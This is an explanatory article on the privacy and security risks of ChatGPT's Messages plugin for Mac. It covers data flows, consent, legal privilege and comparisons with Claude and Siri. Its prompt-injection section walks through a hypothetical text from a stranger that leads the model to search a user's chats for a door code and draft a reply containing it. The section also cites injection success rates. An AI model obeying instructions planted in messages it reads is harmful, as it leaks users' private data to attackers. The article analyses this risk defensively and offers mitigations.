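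The private data is the message history, which Proton notes can contain passwords, authentication codes and client information. For apps that connect to online accounts, OpenAI keeps sign-in credentials out of the model's input, which makes them harder to extract through prompt injection. That safeguard can't protect a password sent in a text, because the model reads the password as part of the message.

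Untrusted content can easily get into a person's messages. Anyone who knows their phone number can text them without first being accepted as a contact, and any member of a group chat can write something that ChatGPT may later read. Messages from familiar names can also be unreliable, because friends forward things they haven't checked and criminals take over accounts.

Some requests expose ChatGPT to more text from strangers than others. A summary of everything the user missed, for example, usually involves more of it than a question about one conversation with a sister. OpenAI also suggests asking ChatGPT to find potential spam, which has the model read the messages most likely to contain something hostile. That request is useful, but it is risky to combine with permission to send texts without the user checking them.

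The plugin sends information out through text messages, which can include attached files. Work and Codex offer other routes, such as the built-in browser, other plugins and commands that use the internet.

Those other plugins can also expose ChatGPT to hostile content. If a user connects their email as well as their texts, anyone with their email address could send them an email with a hidden instruction that leads ChatGPT to search the texts, even if every text on the Mac came from a trusted friend.

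### What the confirmation would stop

Suppose Maria asks ChatGPT to go through yesterday's messages and reply to anything urgent. One message, from an unknown number, looks like a delivery notice but also contains an instruction for an AI model to find the door code for Maria's building in her other chats and send it to that number. The model follows the instruction.

| Step | Would per-send approval stop it? |
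|---|---|
| The text reaches Maria's Mac | No, but nothing happens until she makes a request |
| ChatGPT reads the text along with the others | No, because the approval covers sending and not reading |
| ChatGPT searches her other chats for the code | No, for the same reason |
| ChatGPT drafts a reply that contains the code | No |
| The app shows Maria the draft and the recipient | Yes, if she reads it and refuses |
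| ChatGPT summarises the day's messages for her | No, and the summary may repeat false claims from the text |

The confirmation comes late, but before the text containing Maria's door code is sent. It works well in this case because she has no reason to send the code to a delivery company, so the draft looks wrong. She would find it harder to spot a problem in a reply that only confirmed her address or said she would be out until six.

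Persistent approval would remove that check, but only in chats where Maria had already granted it. She is unlikely to have done so for an unknown number, so if a stranger tries to get ChatGPT to text them something private, it should still ask her to confirm. This is an advantage of OpenAI's decision to limit each approval to one chat.

The risk depends on which chats are approved. If Maria had approved a group of 30 parents from her child's school, any of them could write the misleading text and also receive the reply. A stranger's text might lead ChatGPT to send something false to an approved chat with her husband or her employer. The stranger wouldn't receive that message, but it could still do harm, particularly if it asked for money.

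OpenAI's guide to the plugin advises users to keep per-send approval for chats that may contain "untrusted or misleading instructions". The advice is sound, but users may consider only the chat they are sending to. Whatever else ChatGPT reads during the task also matters, because a text in one chat can affect what it sends to another.

Per-send approval doesn't stop information from leaving in ways that don't involve a text. For example, opening a web page can send information to whoever runs the site. The "Ask for approval" setting helps because it also covers internet use.

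Confirmation doesn't protect Maria from a bad summary either. If a text led ChatGPT to report that her bank had a new phone number, she might call that number herself. ChatGPT wouldn't have asked for her approval, because it wasn't sending a message.

### How well do current models resist?

OpenAI tests its models against two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that should take priority over the user's own. In an indirect attack, the malicious instruction is in material the model receives through a tool. A text message containing a malicious instruction is an indirect attack if the Messages plugin fetches it.

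The most recent percentages that OpenAI has given for both kinds appear in a 3 August update to the system card, or safety report, for its GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives these results:

| Model | Type of attack | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% |
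| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect | 2.94% |

The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It learned through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other. About one in 2,000 (0.05%) of its direct attacks worked on Sol, compared with roughly one in 27 of the indirect attacks. The two tests may differ in difficulty as well as type, so the gap isn't a precise measure of how much harder indirect attacks are to resist. But the indirect figure is the relevant one for the plugin, so the 0.05% figure isn't evidence that texts are safe.

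A success rate of 3.77% is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can send more than one text. If each attempt independently had this chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would work about 54% of the time (1 − 0.9623²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Real attempts aren't independent, because if one text fails, a close copy will probably fail too. More worryingly, a text that works on one person's ChatGPT may work on many others, and sending it to thousands of numbers is cheap.

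TechRepublic cautions that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. They don't mean that one suspicious text in 27 will take control of ChatGPT. Most spam is meant to fool people and contains no instructions for an AI model.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust against jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. A jailbreak is an attempt, usually by the user, to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, whereas in prompt injection the user is the victim. Training against one may help with the other, since both involve text meant to override the model's rules, but better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't show how often a hostile text would succeed.

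Anthropic also reported progress in its June 2026 system card, saying that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Because an outside company built the test, Anthropic had less opportunity to choose attacks that suited its model. But a ranking doesn't show how many attacks succeeded, and the best model on a test can still fail part of it. The record also suggests more improvement than Anthropic describes elsewhere in the card, where it calls Mythos 5 broadly comparable to two earlier Claude models in its vulnerability to attacks during agent tasks, with scores between theirs on coding and computer-use safety tests.

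OpenAI's percentages and Anthropic's ranking can't settle which company's model is safer with texts, because they come from different tests.

### Do these results apply to texts?

What is known about hidden instructions in other sources, such as email, applies in part to texts. TechRepublic lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as places where hidden instructions can arrive. A text fetched by the plugin is a tool response, and the model still has to distinguish the user's wishes from somebody else's. A model that sometimes fails to do this with email will very likely sometimes fail with texts.

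The rate for texts could be quite different, though. A web page or a long document can hide an instruction where few people would look. Most texts are short, and the user may already have seen a strange one on their phone and deleted it. But a request for a favour is normal in a text, so it would stand out less than in a spreadsheet. The model also has less information to judge by when the whole message is one informal sentence.

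The tests also don't measure the outcome that matters to a user. In Maria's case, the model followed the hostile instruction, but the code stayed private if she refused the draft. Requiring approval for each message should therefore make theft by text rarer than successful injection, though how much rarer depends on how carefully people read what they approve. Approval makes no difference if the attacker only wants to distort a summary.

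OpenAI says it continuously monitors for prompt-injection threats. Its security whitepaper describes further protections for custom apps that organisations connect to ChatGPT, including blocking known malicious web domains and checking actions that change something. OpenAI designed those apps to always require the user's explicit confirmation for such actions, whereas users of the Messages plugin can waive confirmation for a chat. The whitepaper dates from June, two months before the plugin, so its description of custom apps doesn't establish that the same protections cover texts.

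A test of the plugin itself would answer the question better. It would put hostile texts into realistic message histories, make ordinary requests such as "What did I miss?", and count separately how often ChatGPT searched for something it shouldn't have, how often it drafted a harmful reply, and how often a human approved one. It would also need to include harmless instructions from friends, because a model that ignored every request in a text would be safe but not very useful. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish that ChatGPT is reliable in every setting. OpenAI makes the same point in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended.

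### Has anyone attacked a user this way?

It is not known whether anyone has misled ChatGPT with an incoming text. The main warnings about the plugin don't describe an attack. Sataua quotes Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, as saying that enabling the plugin introduces "significant risk" to what people have considered a secure channel. Richardson was talking about giving a third party access to decrypted messages, and didn't mention a case of a text misleading ChatGPT. Proton's warning is also about what could happen. The OECD monitor's entry is about the send confirmation and doesn't mention a hostile text.

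This is weak evidence that the plugin is safe. A victim might never notice a successful attack, especially one that altered a summary or leaked information through a website. Someone who found a strange text in their sent messages might also assume ChatGPT had made an ordinary mistake.

### Reducing the risk

Users can weaken each of the three conditions. Naming the chat in the request ("What did Anna say about Friday?") keeps most strangers' texts away from the model, though ChatGPT may still search more widely than the user expected. Deleting old texts that contain passwords leaves less to steal. Keeping per-send approval and the "Ask for approval" setting means a person must approve the main actions that could send data out. It also makes sense to search for spam in a separate task and start a new one before asking ChatGPT to write to anybody, so the spam is no longer in the model's context.

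OpenAI says employers' administrators can enforce Codex settings for approvals, the sandbox and web search. Restricting web search closes one possible route for data to leave, but staff could still send a harmful text.

Anthropic's plugin for texting Claude through iMessage is more restrictive. Incoming texts can reach Claude directly, so the plugin needs tight control over who sends them. The owner can limit access to certain phone numbers or Apple accounts, or to texts they send to themselves. In group chats, the owner can have Claude respond only when somebody addresses it. Changes to the access rules have to come from the terminal, so a sender can't get onto the allowed list by texting Claude.

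Anthropic says this last rule prevents prompt-injection attacks. That is too strong as a general claim, because the rule protects the list of approved senders but an approved friend could still forward a hostile message. Even so, such a list would suit ChatGPT's plugin well. OpenAI's release notes mention no way to limit which chats ChatGPT can read, and the "Always allowed to send" list covers only outgoing texts. If users could restrict reading to people in their contacts, most strangers' texts would never reach the model.

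## Where do the messages go, and who has agreed to it?

The message history stays on the Mac, but the texts ChatGPT needs for a request go to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs. The conversation with ChatGPT is stored on the Mac by default, though the user can choose to store it in the cloud. Some early coverage misreported a statement about storage as a claim that no text ever leaves the computer.

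| What | Where it is | What OpenAI's servers receive |
|---|---|---|
| The message history | In the Messages database on the Mac | Nothing, until a request needs something from it |
| Texts that ChatGPT reads for a request | The plugin finds them on the Mac, and the model processes them on OpenAI's servers | The texts that the plugin passes to the model |
| The ChatGPT conversation, with any texts it quotes or summarises | On the Mac by default | A lasting copy, if the user stores the conversation in the cloud |

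The people who wrote those texts usually won't know that any of this has happened.

### What OpenAI says it keeps

OpenAI says the plugin builds no index and reads Messages only when a request calls for it. Without an index, ChatGPT doesn't need a second full copy of the user's messages, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

Sataua reports that OpenAI also said installing the plugin doesn't upload the message history, and that the desktop app stores its conversations on the user's computer by default. Texts in those conversations therefore don't automatically sync to OpenAI. *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family*, a Freedom of the Press Foundation newsletter, relays a similar statement OpenAI gave to the news site TechCrunch, that message content stays on the user's computer and the company doesn't save it to its servers.

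These statements describe what OpenAI keeps. If a server received a text, used it to write a reply and then discarded it, it would still be true that OpenAI hadn't saved the text.

### Do any texts reach OpenAI's servers?

Any texts the model reads must leave the Mac, because the model doesn't run there. This contradicts Thurrott (2026), which reported that everything runs locally and that ChatGPT doesn't send private messages to OpenAI's servers.

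The texts that the Messages plugin finds almost certainly go to OpenAI's Responses API, an online service through which programs use OpenAI's models. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, explains that Codex sends the output of each tool to this API with the rest of the prompt, and the plugin gives the model such a tool. Bolin was writing about the command-line version of Codex, seven months before the plugin came out, but says the same core underlies every Codex product.

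OpenAI's use of the word "local" probably added to the confusion. In *Prompting*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, a "local" thread means that Codex reads files and runs commands on the user's own machine, not that the model runs there.

Searching on the Mac limits how much text leaves it. If a user asks when they last mentioned the dentist, the plugin can check 40,000 messages locally and pass on only the few that match. A request to describe whom the user talks to, and about what, would require sending far more text. The launch entry in OpenAI's release notes doesn't state how long the servers keep that text after ChatGPT answers.

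The same texts can also go to OpenAI more than once. Bolin explains that each new message goes out with the earlier messages and tool call results from that conversation. If a user asks about Anna's texts and then asks for a lasagne recipe in the same conversation, Anna's texts go along with the recipe request. Codex replaces the older material with something shorter only when the conversation gets very long. Starting a new conversation for an unrelated question avoids resending the texts.

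Sending everything again is less of a privacy problem than it sounds, because the server doesn't have to store the previous request. Bolin says Codex works this way partly to support customers with zero data retention, under which OpenAI processes their data without storing it. Ordinary ChatGPT users may not have the same arrangement.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's newsletter now says that OpenAI processes a user's conversation with ChatGPT. A note at the end says that an earlier version, which had already been emailed to subscribers, described this processing incorrectly, but it doesn't explain the mistake. The newsletter also cites Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, who argues that AI agents connected to cloud providers typically have to be able to read people's data to process it.

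### If the conversation is in the cloud

When a user stores a conversation in the cloud, OpenAI keeps a copy of any texts in it. OpenAI told Fortune that these texts follow the same retention policies as the rest of the conversation, so they can stay on its servers until the user deletes them.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the company's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. OpenAI can keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's account and identity. Those rules are for regular chats, but OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* gives the same 30 days for Codex. Archiving a conversation or locking it behind a PIN doesn't delete it. OpenAI introduced the PIN option in October, and using it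 doesn't change the retention settings.

Texts in a cloud conversation may also contribute to Memories, the information ChatGPT carries from one conversation to another. If someone asks for a summary of their sister's texts about her divorce, ChatGPT might draw on that information months later when helping the same person plan Christmas. OpenAI says that when a user turns off "Reference chat history", what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats is scheduled for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves remain. To remove the sister's texts, the user would also have to delete the conversation.

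OpenAI has described local storage in different ways. In July 2026, it said that desktop Work threads "remain on that computer". Willison (2026) quoted the passage as an unsuccessful attempt to clarify how Work operates. OpenAI now warns, in its guide to Work and Codex, that "messages and task context" may be in the cloud even when the work runs locally. "Messages" here almost certainly means what the user types to ChatGPT, not Apple's app, but the task context could easily include texts that the plugin has fetched.

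This seems to conflict with what OpenAI told journalists in August. The company may have changed how it stores local work, or written a broad warning to cover several features. Until OpenAI explains the difference, users can't assume that local storage means no copy exists elsewhere.

### Copies on the Mac and shared links

Even a conversation that stays on the Mac creates another copy of the texts it quotes. macOS gives the Messages database special protection, but that doesn't automatically extend to ChatGPT's own files. OpenAI says that Codex chats without a project use the `.codex/threads` folder in the user's home folder as their working location. If ChatGPT saves a summary of someone's texts there, other programs on the Mac may be able to open it without Full Disk Access.

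Proton recommends turning on FileVault, which encrypts the Mac's disk. This protects the stored conversations if somebody steals or seizes the computer. It does much less against a malicious program that runs while the user is logged in, because by then the disk is unlocked.

A user can also share the texts by accident. On the day it released the plugin, OpenAI announced that users could share a read-only snapshot of a Codex chat, which anyone with the link can open. The snapshot leaves out tool calls, so it shouldn't include everything the plugin fetched, but it would include any texts that ChatGPT quoted in its answer. Codex removes secrets that fit a known pattern, as many passwords and access keys do, but the user has to spot other private information, such as a friend's medical news.

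### Could the texts train OpenAI's models?

OpenAI could train its models on the messages, depending on the user's plan and settings. Proton says that OpenAI can train on conversations from personal accounts, free or paid, unless the user opts out, while company and school accounts start with training turned off. It also warns that nobody can undo the training.

People with personal accounts can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI, the change applies to new chats, so it's best to make it before the first request about Messages. Proton treats plugin conversations like any others in this respect. It is less clear whether OpenAI would train on a conversation stored only on the Mac, but this matters less to a user who has turned the setting off.

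The default matters more here than in most ChatGPT conversations because much of the material belongs to other people. Even if Anna has turned off training in her own account, her texts could still be used in training through the account of a friend who hasn't.

### Why encryption protects less

The plugin reads Anna's iMessage only after the user's Mac has decrypted it, so it doesn't break Apple's end-to-end encryption. But if the user asks ChatGPT about the message, the app sends the text to OpenAI, which was not part of the conversation.

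Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert whom Sataua interviewed, accepts that the mathematics of encryption still holds but says that letting another system read the decrypted message has "broken the fundamental concept". Dave Richardson of Lookout is more measured, saying that people lose many of the benefits of encryption when they give companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic access to their messages.

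Richardson's version is more accurate. Encryption still keeps out Apple, the mobile networks and anyone intercepting the traffic, and it protects every message that ChatGPT never reads. But the sender can no longer assume that only the people in the chat have the text. With SMS there is less privacy to lose, because the mobile operator could already read the message, but OpenAI is still one more company that has it.

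Walsh worries most about stored copies. If OpenAI holds part of an encrypted conversation, hackers, insiders or governments could try to get it from OpenAI, which Walsh calls a "side door" around the encryption. Governments have sought this kind of access before. Proton recalls that the FBI sought a court order in 2016 to make Apple bypass the security of a locked iPhone, and that the UK demanded access to encrypted iCloud data in 2025. Apple refused the FBI and responded to the UK by withdrawing its strongest iCloud protection from British users.

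Proton adds that OpenAI is subject to American surveillance law, including Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government can incidentally collect an American's messages without an individual warrant. OpenAI can't hand over a text it no longer has, so a conversation that stays on the Mac is much less exposed to this risk than one stored in the cloud.

Proton also describes the plugin as a possible encryption "backdoor". That word usually suggests a hidden weakness that lets outsiders in without users' knowledge, but the plugin gets access only if someone in the conversation installs it and grants the permissions. Proton sells privacy products, and its analysis ends by recommending one of them, the AI assistant Lumo. Its account of deletion and the training setting still agrees with OpenAI's help pages, and its practical advice is useful whichever assistant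 a person prefers.

### Is the plugin like spyware?

Walsh calls the integration "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and says it can function like spyware for people who depend on private communication. He told Sataua that if he enabled it, the people he texts would never learn that a third party could read the conversation.

Richardson can see why people compare the plugin to spyware but finds the term "a little too strong". Spyware typically takes information without the user's permission, while the plugin is off until the user installs it and grants access. He still considers the risk significant.

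Both descriptions are partly right, because they take different people's points of view. The Mac's owner chose the plugin, can see what it is for and can remove it, so calling it spyware is misleading from the owner's point of view. Anna didn't choose it and gets no notice that it can read what she wrote, so in that respect it does resemble spyware for her.

The comparison to spyware still goes too far in one respect. Spyware normally passes messages to somebody who was never meant to see them, such as a jealous partner or a foreign government, while the plugin helps the person Anna was writing to. OpenAI does receive some of her texts, which is a real loss of privacy, but there is no evidence that it uses the plugin to watch her.

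Secrecy matters most to people who would be in danger if exposed, such as a journalist's source or someone planning to leave a violent partner. They can't judge how safe a conversation is if they don't know who or what can read it. Walsh's warning gives them a good reason to ask before texting anything sensitive.

### The other people in the chat

The Next Web points out that one person who enables the plugin exposes the whole group chat, including messages from people who chose Messages because they thought it was private.

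Suppose one parent in a group chat of 30 parents from the same school asks ChatGPT what they missed this week. To answer, ChatGPT may read one parent's account of a child's illness, another's complaint about a teacher and a third's address. None of those parents has agreed to this, and Messages doesn't notify them. They can't opt out, or tell from the chat whether anybody has the plugin.

The chance that somebody in a chat has the plugin rises quickly with the size of the group. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 20 had it, and that each person's choice were independent. A parent in a group of 30 would then face a chance of about 77% that at least one of the other 29 had it (1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.77). In a chat between two people, the chance would be 5%. In a large group it is safer to assume that someone might use the plugin on the chat, although having it doesn't mean that they will.

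Consent is even harder to obtain for old messages. The plugin can search texts from years before August 2026, and nobody writing them could have known that it would exist. Some of the senders will have lost touch with the user, and some will have died. Proton suggests asking contacts for permission before letting ChatGPT process their messages. This is reasonable for a close friend or a small group, but few people will contact everyone they exchanged texts with over ten years.

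Computer History, another OpenAI feature, records some of what a user does in apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. IT Brief reports that OpenAI advises users to turn it off during conversations with other people unless those people have given "prior express consent". The launch note for the Messages plugin contains no similar advice, although the plugin can access far more of what other people have written.

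A newer OpenAI feature avoids the difficulty. Since 28 October, some Pro users in the United States have been able to use iMessage or RCS to text their "dot", an agent that keeps working on tasks between conversations. OpenAI says this gives neither the dot nor the company access to the user's other text conversations. A dot reached this way can't find out what Anna said about dinner unless the user passes on her message.

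### Couldn't anyone take a screenshot?

People could already share private messages without the plugin. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that contacts could just as easily take screenshots, including of Signal or any other encrypted app, and store them with any cloud provider. Sataua adds that people could already forward a text or paste it into ChatGPT. The foundation sees the plugin as a problem of human trust more than of technology, although it says AI amplifies the risk.

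Walsh replies that taking a screenshot breaks the other person's trust but doesn't let a third party into the conversation. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because in both cases the recipient decides to share something, and Anna may feel just as betrayed by a screenshot that ends up in another group chat. OpenAI also says the plugin reads messages only when a request requires it, rather than monitoring the conversation continuously.

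Walsh's argument about quantity is better. He says the change is in how much information AI can quickly search and analyse once it has access. Someone taking a screenshot picks one message to share and has usually read it, but a user of the plugin can ask a broad question and send OpenAI dozens of texts without having looked at them. These may include messages they had forgotten about or would never have chosen to share.

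The screenshot argument does show that changing apps can't solve the whole problem. If Anna moves to Signal, the Messages plugin won't find her new messages, but her friend can still copy them into ChatGPT. She still has to rely on her friend's judgement, and asking her friend may be the simplest way to find out what it is.

### What data protection law might require

OpenAI initially kept Computer History out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and extended it to them on 20 August. The launch note for the Messages plugin, published the same day, lists no regional limits.

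The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't cover what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, which probably includes searching their own family's texts. That exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means of processing the data, or to a business that runs the plugin on its clients' messages.

OpenAI could therefore have duties towards people who have never used ChatGPT, such as telling them what it does with their data. It is hard to see how the company would inform Anna, whom it may know only as a first name in somebody else's conversation. Data protection authorities would have to decide how far those duties go.

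### Lawyers and their clients

Confidentiality has legal consequences for lawyers. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and a client from being used as evidence, but sharing them with outsiders can put that protection at risk. Brianne McClafferty, writing for Holland & Hart on 25 August, says the law here is unsettled and identifies three questions that matter:

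- whether the plugin processed communications between a lawyer and a client;
- whether the processing exposed their content beyond the client's device;
- whether the client acted consistently with an expectation of confidentiality.

The note interprets OpenAI as saying that the plugin processes message content locally by default, and calls this reassuring but not decisive. I think it is less reassuring than the note suggests, because if ChatGPT reads a lawyer's text to summarise it, the text leaves the client's device and goes to OpenAI's servers. This doesn't necessarily end the privilege, since lawyers routinely use outside companies for email and storage. But a client would find it hard to rely on local processing in court.

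A lawyer also can't control what clients install. Holland & Hart advises lawyers to talk to clients about using devices or accounts that third parties can access, through AI or otherwise. It recommends that law firms set rules for AI that can access messages rather than leave its use to personal preference, keep per-send approval on, and use only firm devices to communicate with clients.

Approving each message before it is sent doesn't limit what ChatGPT reads. The firm also recommends that lawyers avoid using text messages for highly sensitive matters, which addresses that risk more directly.

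## Was ChatGPT ahead of Claude, as Tom's Guide said?

ChatGPT could probably do more with a Mac's text messages than Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, but Claude was able to read and send them earlier. Anthropic listed an extension for that in March 2026, five months before OpenAI released its plugin.

### What Tom's Guide claimed

Amanda Caswell, AI editor of the technology site Tom's Guide, wrote *ChatGPT just pulled ahead of Claude with this new Apple Messages feature* on 21 August, the day after the launch. She uses both assistants every day and had recently found many reasons to prefer Claude, but she wrote that OpenAI had now added something "no other AI assistant can currently do". ChatGPT could search a user's texts, draft a reply and send it, while Claude users still had to move the reply into Messages and send it themselves.

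The headline is broader than the article. Caswell compares the assistants on one task and ends by calling the plugin an advantage she can see herself using. She also notes that ChatGPT asks before sending by default and that the plugin needs a Mac with Apple silicon. She concedes that people would need such a feature most on their phones.

She describes the plugin but doesn't report testing it. She includes no requests she made or replies ChatGPT wrote, and she says ChatGPT can "potentially" handle the final step. This is normal for a news story published a day after a launch, but readers can't judge from her daily use of the two assistants how well either one handles texts.

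Her case against Claude depends on the mistaken claim that Apple Messages isn't one of its connectors, Anthropic's name for links to other apps and services.

### Claude could already read and send texts

Anthropic dates its iMessage extension to March 2026 and lists four tools for it, which send a message, read messages, fetch unread messages and search the user's contacts. One of Caswell's examples is asking ChatGPT to text "I'm running 10 minutes late". A Mac owner with Anthropic's extension could already ask Claude to do that.

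Anthropic had also published a longer example, *Turn text threads to researched notes*. In it, the user's friend Sarah has texted to ask for a dessert for 15 people. Claude reads the conversation and finds that a couple of the guests are vegetarian and one needs gluten-free food. It looks up recipes on the web and saves a shopping list in Apple's Notes app. The user then has Claude text Sarah that brownies are coming. This is much the same task as Caswell's other example, in which ChatGPT finds a conversation with a friend, works out what they agreed and sends a follow-up.

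The guide is probably older than the March listing, because it names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Sonnet 4.5 launched in September 2025 and Sonnet 4.6 followed in February 2026. The guide also refers to the "Messages and Notes connectors", so Caswell's statement is wrong even in Anthropic's terminology.

To install the extension, a user opens the connector settings in Claude's desktop app and enables Messages under "Desktop extensions". The user then has to approve a macOS permission prompt before Claude can access Messages or Contacts. The extension probably needs Full Disk Access too, as similar tools do. Companies on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans have been able to disable desktop extensions since August 2025, so some employees may not be able to install it.

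It is less clear whether Claude asks the user to approve each text. The macOS prompts only control access to the app, but Claude has its own permission prompts for tools. The entry *texting* in Glama's directory of AI add-ons describes an independent texting plugin for Claude that triggers "a normal permission prompt" before each send. Anthropic's extension probably triggers the same prompt, but its description, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't promise one by default.

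Caswell's mistake is understandable. OpenAI announced its plugin on X and in its release notes, but Anthropic's March 2026 release notes cover new charts and spreadsheet features without mentioning the iMessage extension. Caswell would have found the extension by searching Anthropic's directory.

### Texting Claude Code from a phone

Anthropic also has an iMessage plugin for its programming agent, Claude Code. It reads the Mac's message database and replies through AppleScript, much as OpenAI's plugin probably does. The plugin's directory entry, Anthropic's *iMessage*, shows 15,728 installs, but the figure is undated and may include installs from after August.

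Claude Code's plugin has a different purpose from OpenAI's. It lets people text a request to themselves while they're out, and Claude Code works on it on their Mac at home and texts back the answer. OpenAI's plugin can't do this, as iClarified reported at launch, so Claude was ahead here.

It is much harder to set up, though. The user has to:

1. install Claude Code and Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code;
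2. install the plugin by typing a command;
3. give the terminal Full Disk Access;
4. restart Claude Code with an option that turns on channels, which pass outside messages to a running session;
5. run a configuration command and send themselves a text.

The Mac also has to stay on with a Claude Code session open, or messages won't reach Claude. Anthropic still calls channels a research preview. Individual subscribers can turn them on themselves, but on Team and Enterprise plans an owner has to enable them first.

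Claude Code may ask for permission before its first reply. If a prompt appears while the user is out, the session pauses until they respond, although some channels can forward the prompt to a phone. The terminal confirms that Claude has sent a reply but doesn't show the text, which appears only in Messages. This hardly matters when users are texting themselves, but if they also let a friend text Claude, they could easily miss what Claude told the friend.

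Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through a channel can approve or deny Claude's use of tools in that session. A user who adds a friend so that the friend can ask Claude a question might not realise that the friend could also approve a command on the user's Mac.

Anthropic describes the plugin as "fully local", but as with OpenAI's plugin, any texts the model reads still leave the computer.

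Few people would go through this setup to tell someone they are running late. The plugin is also poorly suited to that task because Anthropic designed it mainly for replying to incoming messages. Caswell could reasonably have left the plugin out of an article for general readers, but the desktop extension directly contradicts her claim.

### Claude's email feature

Caswell says Anthropic gave Claude the ability to send emails a day before OpenAI's plugin came out, but it was at least two days before. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported the feature on 18 August and quoted Anthropic's announcement. Claude can write and send a reply to an email thread when a user asks, and Anthropic added, "You control when it needs your approval."

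Before that, Claude could summarise a user's Gmail messages and pick out tasks, but couldn't send a reply, according to Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026). It could already send Outlook email, a feature Anthropic added on 7 July for organisations whose administrators allow it.

Schoon's headline makes the Gmail feature sound riskier than it was for most users. By default, Claude asked for approval before it sent, replied to or forwarded an email, as Schoon's article explains. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decided whether staff could skip the approval. Schoon reported that sending was available only on paid plans, while OpenAI included free users when it launched the Messages plugin.

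Two days before Caswell's article, Tom's Guide published Elton Jones's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, which recommends keeping approval on for every email because an unreviewed mistake could have severe consequences. The same advice applies to texts.

Claude and ChatGPT therefore had similar rules in August. Both asked for approval by default and let users turn this off. OpenAI's persistent approval is narrower, because it covers one chat. Anthropic sets permissions for each tool, so a user who lets Claude send emails without asking presumably does so for every recipient.

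The companies also handle retrieved messages differently. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Anthropic stores the emails Claude retrieves on its servers with the chat, and that deleting the chat deletes them. Anthropic doesn't train its models on data from the Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar connectors. But if someone with a personal account has allowed training, Anthropic may train on answers in which Claude repeats details from those emails. Anthropic mentions only the three Google services in its promise not to train on connector data, so the promise may not cover texts.

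### Siri could send texts too

Caswell mentions Siri, Apple's assistant, only to say that ChatGPT isn't replacing it on the iPhone. But Siri has been able to send dictated texts since 2011, so it could already handle her "running late" example, including on a phone.

Searching old texts is a newer ability. On 8 June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Siri that can, for instance, find a restaurant recommendation a friend texted. Developers could test it from that day, but Apple didn't release it to the public until 14 September, 25 days after OpenAI released its plugin. Most Mac owners therefore couldn't use it when Caswell wrote her article.

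Siri AI is part of macOS 27, so there is no plugin to install. It can draft a text with the punctuation and tone the user normally uses with that person. Apple also says Siri can send messages and edit one the user has just sent. On the Mac, Siri AI requires an M1 or later chip, or the A18 Pro in the MacBook Neo. Mac users in the European Union can use it, but Apple has not released it in China while it works through regulatory requirements.

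In August, the Freedom of the Press Foundation recommended Siri AI to people who want this kind of help without involving OpenAI. It said the feature would run "on-device using Apple's Private Cloud Compute", but those are two different things. Apple's smaller models run on the device, while requests that need a larger model go to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. A text can therefore leave the Mac with Siri too. Apple says it doesn't store personal data on those servers and can't see it, and that outside experts can check this, which is a stronger commitment than OpenAI makes for ChatGPT.

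Siri is less capable with longer tasks. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, quotes a review by Federico Viticci of MacStories, who found Siri's models worse than the competition for anything beyond simple questions. Siri also lacked the "agent mode" he wanted, so he couldn't give up Codex. He still came to like Siri AI because it can do things in apps that no outside agent can. This suggests Siri would suit someone looking for one old text, while ChatGPT would be better for going through yesterday's messages and drafting several follow-ups.

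By default, Siri repeats a text and asks for confirmation before sending it. *Send Text Messages via Siri Automatically without Confirmation* (Rees, 2026) describes a setting that turns this off. The setting seems to apply to every recipient, so it would be broader than ChatGPT's approval for a single chat. Rees tried it on an iPhone, and the Mac may behave differently.

The table compares the three assistants on a Mac, using Anthropic's desktop extension for Claude.

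| | ChatGPT | Claude | Siri AI in macOS 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Available since** | 20 August 2026 | March 2026 or earlier | 14 September 2026, as a beta |
| **Finding old texts** | Searches the whole history | Reads messages, but has no listed tool for searching their text | Searches messages through Apple's index |
| **Sending** | iMessage, SMS and RCS | iMessage. SMS and RCS are undocumented | Sends through Messages |
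| **Setup** | Install the plugin, then grant several Mac permissions | Install the extension, then grant Mac permissions | Built in |
| **Approval** | Asks before each text unless the user has approved the chat | Probably asks before each text | Asks by default on the iPhone, and probably on the Mac |
| **Processing** | Searches on the Mac. The model runs on OpenAI's servers | Reads on the Mac. The model runs on remote servers | On the Mac or on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers |

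### Other agents that send texts

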